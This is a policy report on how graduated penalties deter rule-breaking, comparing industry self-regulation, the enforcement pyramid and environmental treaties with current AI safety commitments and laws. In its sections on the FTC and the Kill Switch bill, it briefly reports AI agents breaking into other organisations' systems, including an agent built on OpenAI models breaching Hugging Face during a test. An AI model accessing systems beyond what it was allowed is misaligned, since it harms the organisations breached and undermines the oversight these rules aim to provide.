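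Before the programme began, members and non-members were reducing their emissions at about the same rate, allowing for size and other differences. After 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. A second test, which measured each plant against the rest of its sector, also showed members improving more slowly. That difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own past, so they were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

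Members may have looked worse because they reported their emissions more carefully, or because the programme turned public attention towards companies outside it. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that, from 1988 to 2001, plants in the programme emitted about 16 percent more toxic pollution than similar plants outside it. In a separate study, they found that members had fewer accidents. Responsible Care may have helped in areas where companies had their own reasons to improve.

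These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies will comply without the threat of penalties. In Tenbrunsel and Messick's emissions experiment, managers cooperated more with no penalty than with a weak one, but they were in a study and weren't spending a company's money. The chemical companies also had a motive that those managers lacked, because the public rarely distinguished one chemical company from another. A heavy polluter could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change little.

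The programme did become stricter. Responding to the criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie of the industry association said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. Even so, the study cannot show what a graduated penalty would have achieved, because no earlier version of Responsible Care had working penalties to serve as a comparison.

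### Peer pressure with a regulator behind it

The nuclear industry also relied on embarrassing executives, apparently with much better results. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979. Joseph Rees titled his standard history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, explains that the utilities oversee INPO but gave it the authority to press individual members to change.

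INPO's inspectors visit each plant and rate it from 1, the best, to 5. In Rees's account, INPO's head showed each utility's ratings, by name, at an annual meeting of chief executives. The public never saw them. The ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed members | The members themselves | INPO's inspectors |
| Pressure from peers | Meetings of executives | Ratings shown to all chief executives |
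| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion, never used | Telling the NRC, which can close a plant |
| Competition among members | Strong | Limited by regulation |

INPO's heaviest penalty was to tell the NRC about its assessment of a plant, which it had done only twice when King and Lenox were writing. In one of those cases, the NRC ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that INPO may have succeeded because "informed outsiders" could enforce its standards. Rivals have reasons to protect or to damage one another that an outside agency doesn't share.

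Peer pressure was not always enough. Rees describes how years of criticism from INPO had little effect on the managers of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board, and its top executives left the following year. Despite the earlier warnings, the managers acted only when an agency that could shut the plant stepped in.

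It's hard to say how much of the improvement in nuclear safety INPO caused. Every US nuclear utility belongs to it, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. Jeff Place of INPO gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the White House commission considered a similar body for oil companies. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal (2010) that it would supplement strong federal regulation.

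### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* describes an "enforcement pyramid" of increasingly severe responses to a company that breaks a rule. The regulator first tries to persuade the company to comply. If the company resists, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal ones, and may finally suspend or revoke its licence. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

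A regulator doesn't know at first whether a company made an honest mistake or is calculating what it can get away with. Punishing every company immediately would antagonise those that meant to comply, but relying only on persuasion would let the others exploit the regulator. A company's response to persuasion shows which kind it is. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works better when the regulator can ultimately impose very severe penalties, because companies then have more reason to settle early.

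Under the pyramid, the regulator escalates when a company fails to put things right, whereas a ladder of fines escalates with the number of past violations. Requiring the company to repair the damage or hand over the missing report at the first step removes part of the profit from early violations, when penalties are low.

Economists have since found good evidence that escalating penalties work for a real regulator. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer (2020) studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency enforces the Clean Air Act. The agency fines repeat offenders more heavily and puts the worst on a list of high-priority violators, which it scrutinizes more closely until they fix their problems. The economists estimated a model of how plants decide to invest in cleaner equipment and used it to simulate enforcement that ignored a plant's record. With the same total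 fines, the damage from pollution would have been 164 percent higher. Keeping the damage the same would have taken 519 percent more in fines.

These figures depend on the model, but unlike those from the laboratory games, they come from the behaviour of real plants with large sums at stake. Escalation reduced fines because most plants invested to avoid the higher steps or to get off the list. The agency could also inspect plants and force them to change, and no plant could leave its jurisdiction without closing or moving abroad.

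There is less support for relying on persuasion alone. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) found that one additional fine against a US pulp or paper mill reduced water pollution violations in that state by about two-thirds the following year, mostly because other mills took notice. Non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect. In a survey of 233 US companies by Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan, 63 percent had taken some action to improve their compliance after hearing of penalties against others. The news mainly reminded them to check their own procedures and reassured them that complying was not foolish. Ostrom expected small penalties to remind and reassure the members of a commons in much the same way.

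The way first contact is made also seems to matter. Toni Makkai and Braithwaite found that Australian nursing homes complied better after inspectors showed disapproval but treated the managers with respect. Compliance fell after inspectors treated the managers as bad people or were merely tolerant. Fewer studies have tested the whole pyramid. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker surveyed companies that had dealt with Australia's competition regulator and found only limited evidence that escalating in response to a company's behaviour improved its compliance.

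### Do states break treaties on purpose?

No regulator can revoke a state's licence for breaking a treaty. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that treaties seldom need one, because states usually join treaties that serve their interests and officials then follow the rules as a matter of routine. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous treaties, states' lack of money or expertise, or the need for more time to adjust. They argued that punishment solves none of these problems, and that the other members should clarify the rule, ask for reports, and help the state comply.

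George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was generally high and that members rarely punished anyone, but they thought this was because most treaties require little more of states than they would have done anyway. They defined the "depth" of an agreement as how far it moves members away from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements create stronger temptations to cheat and so need heavier penalties.

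In the four-member game, a self-interested member gains 3 units by breaking a rule that each member must contribute 5, and 12 by breaking a rule that each must contribute all 20. If the group detects half of all violations, a fine of 6 is enough to deter violations of the first rule, and a fine of 24 is enough for the second. A group with a fine of 6 might comply perfectly with the 5-unit rule for years, conclude that members are trustworthy and mild penalties work, and then see compliance collapse when it adopts the 20-unit rule with the same fine.

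The two sides disagree about the first response to a breach. Help should come first if most breaches are unintentional, but if they are deliberate, help rewards the violator, and a mild penalty suits only a shallow agreement. Both sides could be right about different treaties, or about different members of the same treaty.

#### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The parties finalised its non-compliance procedure in 1992, and it is one of the few graduated schemes in a major treaty. A committee of ten parties reviews each case, and a member that expects to miss its target can report itself. The parties may offer money and technical help, issue a caution, or suspend the member's privileges under the treaty, including its rights to trade in the chemicals and to receive funding.

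In 1995 Russia and several other countries of the former Soviet bloc announced that they would miss the 1996 deadline for ending production. Russia's economy had collapsed, so the delay was largely due to the lack of capacity that Chayes and Chayes described. The parties made further financial help conditional on regular data from Russia and restricted its exports of the chemicals. Russia objected to the restrictions but kept supplying data, and foreign donors helped pay to close its factories. Production ended in 2000, almost five years late.

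Under later decisions about other countries, a member that kept to an agreed plan for returning to compliance was typically treated as a party in good standing and continued to receive help. The same decision included a warning that, if the member failed, the parties might stop others from supplying it with the chemicals. The first step therefore carried almost no penalty, but the decision set out a harsher one that could follow.

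The Montreal Protocol worked very well, and use of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99 percent. Downs and his colleagues have a reasonable answer, which is that the main producers were developing substitutes and stood to gain from selling them, so the treaty asked less of them than the size of the reduction suggests. The treaty's formal procedure also depends on what members report, and it did not detect a violation that scientists found by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they announced that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown on illegal production.

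#### Climate

The Kyoto Protocol, which limited the emissions of 37 industrialised countries and the European Union from 2008 to 2012, had a much more precise penalty. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 percent. If it was allowed 100 units and emitted 120, it would lose 26 from its next allowance. The extra 30 percent is equivalent to interest of about 5.4 percent a year on a five-year loan.

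The penalty was weak because a country helps negotiate its own next limit. The country in the example could ask for 126 in the next period and lose nothing, or refuse any limit. The treaty also gave the other states no means of collecting the debt, so a country had little to fear from them.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to reduce its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 percent above it. In December 2011 the government gave notice that it was withdrawing, saying that meeting the target would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the commitment period ended, so Canada avoided the penalty, which was a stricter limit in the next period. The penalty would have had little effect even if Canada had stayed, because it had already made clear that it would accept no limit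 for that period. Japan and Russia remained members and also refused new limits.

A smaller penalty in the same treaty worked better. Countries could trade emission permits only if they had a reliable system for reporting their emissions. In April 2008 the enforcement body suspended Greece from trading because its reporting system was inadequate. Greece improved the system and regained its rights in November. Bulgaria, which had permits to sell, lost the same rights in 2010 and recovered them early the next year. Fixing a reporting system is much cheaper than cutting a country's emissions, and the suspended rights were worth money immediately.

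Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took part fully in Kyoto's first period complied, nine of them only by using permits or credits from elsewhere. Despite this compliance, Kyoto's record is much closer to what Downs and his colleagues predicted than to what Chayes and Chayes did. Emissions in the former Soviet bloc had fallen sharply when its economies collapsed, so many of those countries could meet their limits without doing anything. The country for which the limit proved very expensive left.

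### The option to leave

A member that can leave will do so rather than pay a fine larger than the value of its membership, V, so the most it can lose is V. By the deterrence condition, the top step of any schedule can deter it only if V is at least b/p, which is 20 in the earlier example. If membership is worth only 15, raising the top fine from 60 to 6,000 adds no deterrence.

| Agreement | What a member lost by leaving | Heaviest penalty for a member that stayed |
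|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Services of the trade association | Expulsion |
| INPO | Probably its insurance | Closure of a plant by the NRC |
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in the chemicals with members, and any funding | Suspension of those privileges |
| Kyoto Protocol | The right to trade permits | Excess plus 30 percent from the next allowance |

A company lost little by leaving Responsible Care. Jennifer Nash points out that companies can enjoy many of a trade association's benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining it. Leaving INPO has serious consequences. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, writes that a US plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A utility that left would also escape only its peers' pressure, because it would still face government pressure from the NRC.

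The Montreal Protocol bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. The economist Scott Barrett considers these trade restrictions central to its success, because they made staying out more costly as more countries joined and the market outside shrank. When few countries have joined, the same ban costs an outsider almost nothing, so it may fail in an agreement's early years, when it is most needed.

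A member can also violate an agreement and leave before the penalty falls due. Canada emitted more than it had promised under Kyoto for most of the period and left before anybody could add up its total emissions. Kyoto required a year's notice, but a notice period does little good if it ends before the penalty falls due. Holding members liable for violations committed before they left would help only if somebody could enforce this, as a national court can against a company.

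Mild early penalties reduce the risk that a member will leave over a small dispute. They can't make up for a membership that is worth too little, and this problem grows as the agreement demands more of its members. If a stricter rule raises the gain from violating from 10 to 30, membership must be worth 60 instead of 20. A government that licenses companies can meet that requirement more easily than a group of rivals, because a company can lose its right to operate.

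## What penalties do AI reporting and safety agreements carry today?

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a licence to train a large AI model, so a company cannot lose one for breaking a safety promise. As of early December 2026, the commitments that leading AI companies have made to one another carry no fines. Laws in the EU, California and New York that cover the largest models do carry fines, but only New York's sets a higher maximum for repeat violations.

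### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term his administration now uses for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes chips for training AI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

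The text is only 308 words long, according to an Associated Press story that KSL published. It describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
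3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

None of these layers requires a company to tell the government or a rival about a training run, and the findings go to the company's own board.

The wording is also weak. The signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. A former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment, explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a clause. The signatories used "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and set standards. They did commit their companies to the framework whether or not it becomes law,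 according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalty for a company that ignores it, and the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that it lacks any formal enforcement mechanism.

The outside auditor is the layer most likely to catch a violation, but the signatories did not define who may serve as auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to areas where it expects to do well, and still claim to have met the commitment. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but her objection doesn't depend on that. The company being checked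 would choose p, the probability of detection in the deterrence condition.

The Accord became slightly more concrete on 3 December, when administration officials met the companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Outsiders can now check at least one of these promises, by seeing whether each company has hired an auditor by the new year. The White House statement, as CNA reports it, mentions no penalty for missing a date.

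### Could the Federal Trade Commission punish a broken promise?

Critics of the Accord argue that companies will not police themselves. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Sarah Myers West, a former FTC adviser, told the Associated Press that even the voluntary commitments AI companies made under President Biden had more specific guidelines for testing and transparency reports than the Accord does.

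A commentary from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, is more hopeful. The companies made their promises in public, and the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company falsely tells the public that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The FTC could then enforce the Accord without having signed it.

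An FTC case usually works like a steep graduated penalty. For an ordinary first deception, the agency mostly obtains an order to stop, with no fine. A company that violates the order can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Facebook paid nothing under the 2012 order that settled charges it had broken its privacy promises, but in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. FTC orders usually last 20 years, so a company can't clear its record by behaving well for a few months.

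As with the ladder of 4, 20 and 60, a calculating company can break its promise once, accept the order and comply from then on. Facebook's fine also came seven years after its order. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the time between generations of models is now "measured in weeks", so a company could release many models before the heavy penalty arrived.

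The FTC would also have to prove that the company made a claim that could be false, which is hard when the claim is about what companies "should" do. The December dates are specific enough to help, but the White House published them, so the agency would probably need a statement from the company itself. Even then, the case would be about whether the company had misled consumers, and rivals that had paid to comply would get nothing.

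According to the Cato commentary, the Accord also leaves open when controls count as "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from a lawsuit, and whether the government might use export controls instead of fines as a punishment. Cato warns that this gives the executive branch wide latitude to penalise companies with little justification. Members of an agreement with graduated penalties know what the next step is, but under the Accord it could be nothing or a ban on selling a model abroad.

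The FTC is already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An official confirmed the investigation the day after the Accord was signed, so a breach of the Accord is unlikely to have prompted it. The investigation follows a series of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' systems. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that a company's liability under consumer protection law extends to what its agents do. Companies may therefore be held liable for harm their models cause even if they have made no pledge, but this does not penalise a company for failing to disclose a training run.

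Baker Botts adds that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also vice chair of the White House task force on super intelligence, which is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Ferguson has promised to strictly enforce existing law against bad conduct, and has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

### What the companies have pledged on their own

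Two weeks before the signing, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing much more than the Accord contains. The law firm Holland & Knight describes his proposal as three escalating steps. In the first, each company would give independent evaluators ongoing access to its systems, similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company follows its safety procedures and report incidents as they happen. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.

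In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on checkpoints. A model that can, for example, exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before the company developed it further or released it. Companies might also limit training computing power, the kinds of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step would extend the limits to other countries, with international inspections.

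Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press in October that the company was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts. These pledges affect detection but not the penalty. An evaluator who sits in on safety meetings will probably notice more violations than one who reads an annual report. With no fine attached, better detection deters a company only through what it would lose if others found out, such as customers or regulators' trust. Unlike bank supervisors, whose agencies can fine a bank or restrict its business, AI evaluators work under contracts with the company they are evaluating.

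The checkpoints would instead deter companies through delay. A company that failed a safety test would have to stop until it passed, much as Greece lost its right to trade emission permits until it repaired its reporting system. A three-month delay could cost a leading AI company far more than most fines. However, somebody would have to declare that the model had failed and make the company stop, and the companies have not yet made the agreement that the proposal depends on.

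Anthropic's 2023 safety policy included a voluntary pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Nobody could penalise Anthropic for the change because it had not made the pledge to any other party. The change resembles what conditional cooperators do in a public goods game when others hold back. Seven months later, Amodei proposed that companies slow down together. This fits that pattern, but a company that wanted credit for restraint without practising it would propose the same thing. His readiness to accept outside evaluators before other companies do is some evidence against the cynical reading, since that step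 burdens Anthropic even if nobody follows.

### Laws that set fines

An October 2023 executive order by President Biden required compute reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps). Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act is currently the closest thing to a compute-reporting rule with a penalty. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, so the notice can be due before training ends. The developer may argue in the notice that its model is an exception. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in this category, which gives rivals some information about who has reported.

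A developer that breaks its duties intentionally or negligently faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage limit is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. The European Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, so its fines should be graduated by seriousness, but the maximum is the same for a second violation as for the first. By contrast, the EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on large online platforms, allows fines of up to 10 percent of turnover for a first violation and 20 percent if the company repeats it within eight years.

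The Commission can also take milder steps than a fine, such as opening a dialogue with a developer before demanding changes, and harsher ones, such as restricting a model's sale or having it withdrawn from the market. This gives it most of the steps in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, although the Act does not require it to take them in order. To detect violations, it can demand documents and evaluate models, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risk. Its power to fine these developers began only on 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use that power.

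#### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. They don't have to report a training run just because it is large.

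The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and the maximum does not rise for repeat offenders. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters because regulators otherwise have little chance of learning about an incident that a company conceals.

A developer also violates SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own published framework. This is close to the intermediate case that Ostrom's account left open, in which members write the rule and an outside authority enforces it. Enforcement could make companies take their promises more seriously, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that has promised too much can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

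New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to much the same companies and gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its penalties are graduated, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had limits of $10 million and $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the lower figures before signing it, keeping the threefold increase for later violations.

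Under the deterrence condition, the smaller fines deter only companies that would gain little by concealing an incident. If New York detects half of all concealed incidents, a fine of $1 million deters a company only if it gains less than $500,000 by concealing one. A fine of $3 million deters gains of up to $1.5 million. The higher fine therefore changes a calculating company's decision only when the gain lies between those two figures. The smallest company that the law's main duties cover takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could easily gain more than $1.5 million by concealing an incident that would have interrupted its business for two days. Under the legislature's original figures, the range would have run from $5 million to $15 million.

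These sums may understate the cost to the company. One concealed incident could involve several violations, each with its own fine, and a public lawsuit could drive away customers. Shimshack and Ward's study of paper mills also suggests that fining one company can lead others to comply. But if the state fines are to deter a large developer, it will have to be mostly for reasons other than their size.

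Illinois has its own statute, SB 315, so a company could have to answer to more than one state for the same conduct.

#### Bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in July 2026 could change these penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and would allow the department to order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company that withheld a report for 30 days could owe $60 million. Because the fines are daily, the total would grow the longer a violation lasted, with no need to count past offences. The higher rate for defying an emergency order would also tie the penalty to the seriousness of the violation.

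However, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it.

The FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers, putting laws like New York's in doubt. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, released an outline under which stricter state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her new version would also expand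 incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump remains president. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for rules on advanced models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

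### Why rivals can't simply fine one another

The companies might try to fill the gap by writing a schedule of fines into the Accord, but US antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements among competitors, such as price fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", whatever their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

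Lawyers at Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, in which case even a compelling safety argument would probably not save it. Companies that invest jointly in safety research but each set their own timetable face much less legal risk than companies that promise one another to slow down.

Penalties increase the antitrust risk. Companies can adopt similar safety standards without making an agreement, but a schedule of fines is strong evidence that they have made one. The Supreme Court has also condemned this kind of private enforcement. In the 1930s, American dress designers formed the Fashion Originators' Guild to stop shops from selling copies of their designs. Members refused to supply shops that sold copies. The guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, audited its members'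 books and heavily fined members who supplied blacklisted shops. In 1941 the Court upheld an FTC order against the guild and rejected its defence that copying was itself wrong. The Court counted the guild's monitoring, tribunals and penalties against it, although they were much like those of the lasting commons that Ostrom studied.

Withdrawing good standing carries less legal risk than a fine, up to a point. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, a 1985 case about a purchasing cooperative for office-supply shops, the Court decided that expelling a member is not automatically illegal. Expulsion might be if the group has market power or controls something members need in order to compete. A club whose benefits are worth little can probably expel members lawfully, but the threat won't deter them. If no AI company could compete without the benefits, the threat would work and a court would be much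 more likely to forbid it.

Sharing reports among rivals carries a smaller antitrust risk. Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, but a company's plans for its next training run reveal much about its next product. Reporting to a government agency instead, as companies do in the EU and California, avoids most of this problem.

#### Safe harbours

Holland & Knight conclude that the existing antitrust exemptions give only partial protection. Under the main one, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and a venture that has notified the Justice Department and the FTC owes only actual damages if it loses a lawsuit, instead of the usual triple damages. AI companies could probably use the Act to develop safety tests together. But it excludes most agreements that restrict a member's research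 outside the venture, such as a limit on each company's own training runs.

The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Congress designed the Act mainly to expand supplies in an emergency, so an agreement to slow production would be a poor fit. The Justice Department will also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, though a favourable answer doesn't stop customers or competitors from suing.

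Since a 1961 Supreme Court decision, rivals have generally been able to lobby together for a law without violating the Sherman Act, even if the law would restrict competition. The six signatories could therefore jointly ask Congress for graduated fines that they could not safely impose on one another. Amodei acknowledged the legal difficulty in his essay and suggested that the government could mediate, or could waive antitrust restrictions. His first step needs no agreement among competitors, which may be one reason companies have acted on it and not on the others.

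### Reports, detection and penalties compared

| Instrument | What a company must report | Who detects violations | First penalty | Later penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Findings on its controls, to its own board | Internal team and an auditor it hires | None | None |
| Embedded evaluators (Anthropic, OpenAI) | No fixed list; evaluators have access | The evaluators | None | None |
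| FTC action on broken promises | Nothing, but public claims must not deceive | FTC investigators | Usually an order to stop | More than $50,000 per violation of the order |
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, within two weeks | European Commission, with scientific advisers | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same maximum |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days; summaries of risk assessments | The company, its employees and the attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Same maximum |
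| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | The company and state officials | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Certain incidents, within 15 days | The company and the Department of Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day | Up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

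## Which penalty schedule would suit compute reporting among rival AI firms?

No law or agreement in force combines a duty to report large training runs with a maximum penalty that rises for repeat offenders. Anyone designing such a rule can start by comparing AI companies with the groups in which penalties have worked. The table's last column shows whether each condition would help or hinder a penalty schedule among AI companies.

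| Condition | Where penalties worked | AI companies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few parties who can talk | Groups in the fishery game that agreed on their own fines | Six signatories to the Accord, who meet with officials present | Favouring |
| Unequal size | Castellón, where officials probably fitted fines to what a farmer could pay | Turnover and computing capacity differ greatly | Unsettled |
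| Gain from a violation | Greece under Kyoto, where repairing a reporting system cost little | A hidden run could be worth billions of dollars | Opposing |
| Detection | Irrigation canals, where each farmer watched the next | Missed deadlines are easy to see, hidden runs are not | Opposing |
| Option to leave | US power plants, which can't escape their regulator | Leaving the Accord is easy, leaving a large market is not | Unsettled |
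| A last round | Villages whose members expected to be neighbours for life | One company may expect a decisive lead | Opposing |

### A small group of unequal companies

A group as small as the Accord's six signatories can agree on what counts as a late report, and fines in the fishery game helped only after that kind of discussion. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competing AI companies, also gives a reason to prefer a small field, because total risk rises in its calibrated cases as companies join the race. But antitrust law limits what the six may agree on among themselves, and they can't make commitments for companies that did not sign.

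The firms' unequal size is harder to account for. A flat fine that would ruin a small developer would be trivial to a large one, so a percentage of turnover seems fairer. But a young company with rich investors and few customers can afford a very large training run, and a fine of 3 percent of its turnover would barely affect it. A minimum fine, such as the €15 million in the EU's AI Act, partly fixes this problem. Tying the fine to the amount of computing in the unreported run would help more.

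Inequality can also give the other parties more time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause advanced AI development, either of which might secretly continue. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from picking up the leader's advances. That help fades as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped. A follower with as much computing capacity as the leader needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

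However, a trailing company may be more willing to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. Each unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

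Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often people chose unsafe development. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also took more risks than those ahead, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Compute reports could therefore make a company readier to comply by showing that its rivals are complying, or lead it to cut corners by showing how far behind it is.

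These participants were individuals, and nobody could fine them. No experiment has tested penalties on companies like those that signed the Accord. Language models are no substitute either, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading models played the same game with more extreme policies than people did.

### What a fine means to a company with $40 billion in turnover

A $1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of revenue for a company with a yearly turnover of $40 billion. The table compares that fine with larger ones and gives the largest gain each would deter under the deterrence condition.

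| Fine | Amount | Equivalent revenue | Gain deterred at 50% detection | Gain deterred at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's maximum, and New York's for a first violation | $1 million | 13 minutes | $0.5 million | $0.1 million |
| New York's maximum for a later violation | $3 million | 39 minutes | $1.5 million | $0.3 million |
| 3% of turnover, as in the EU's AI Act | $1.2 billion | 11 days | $600 million | $120 million |
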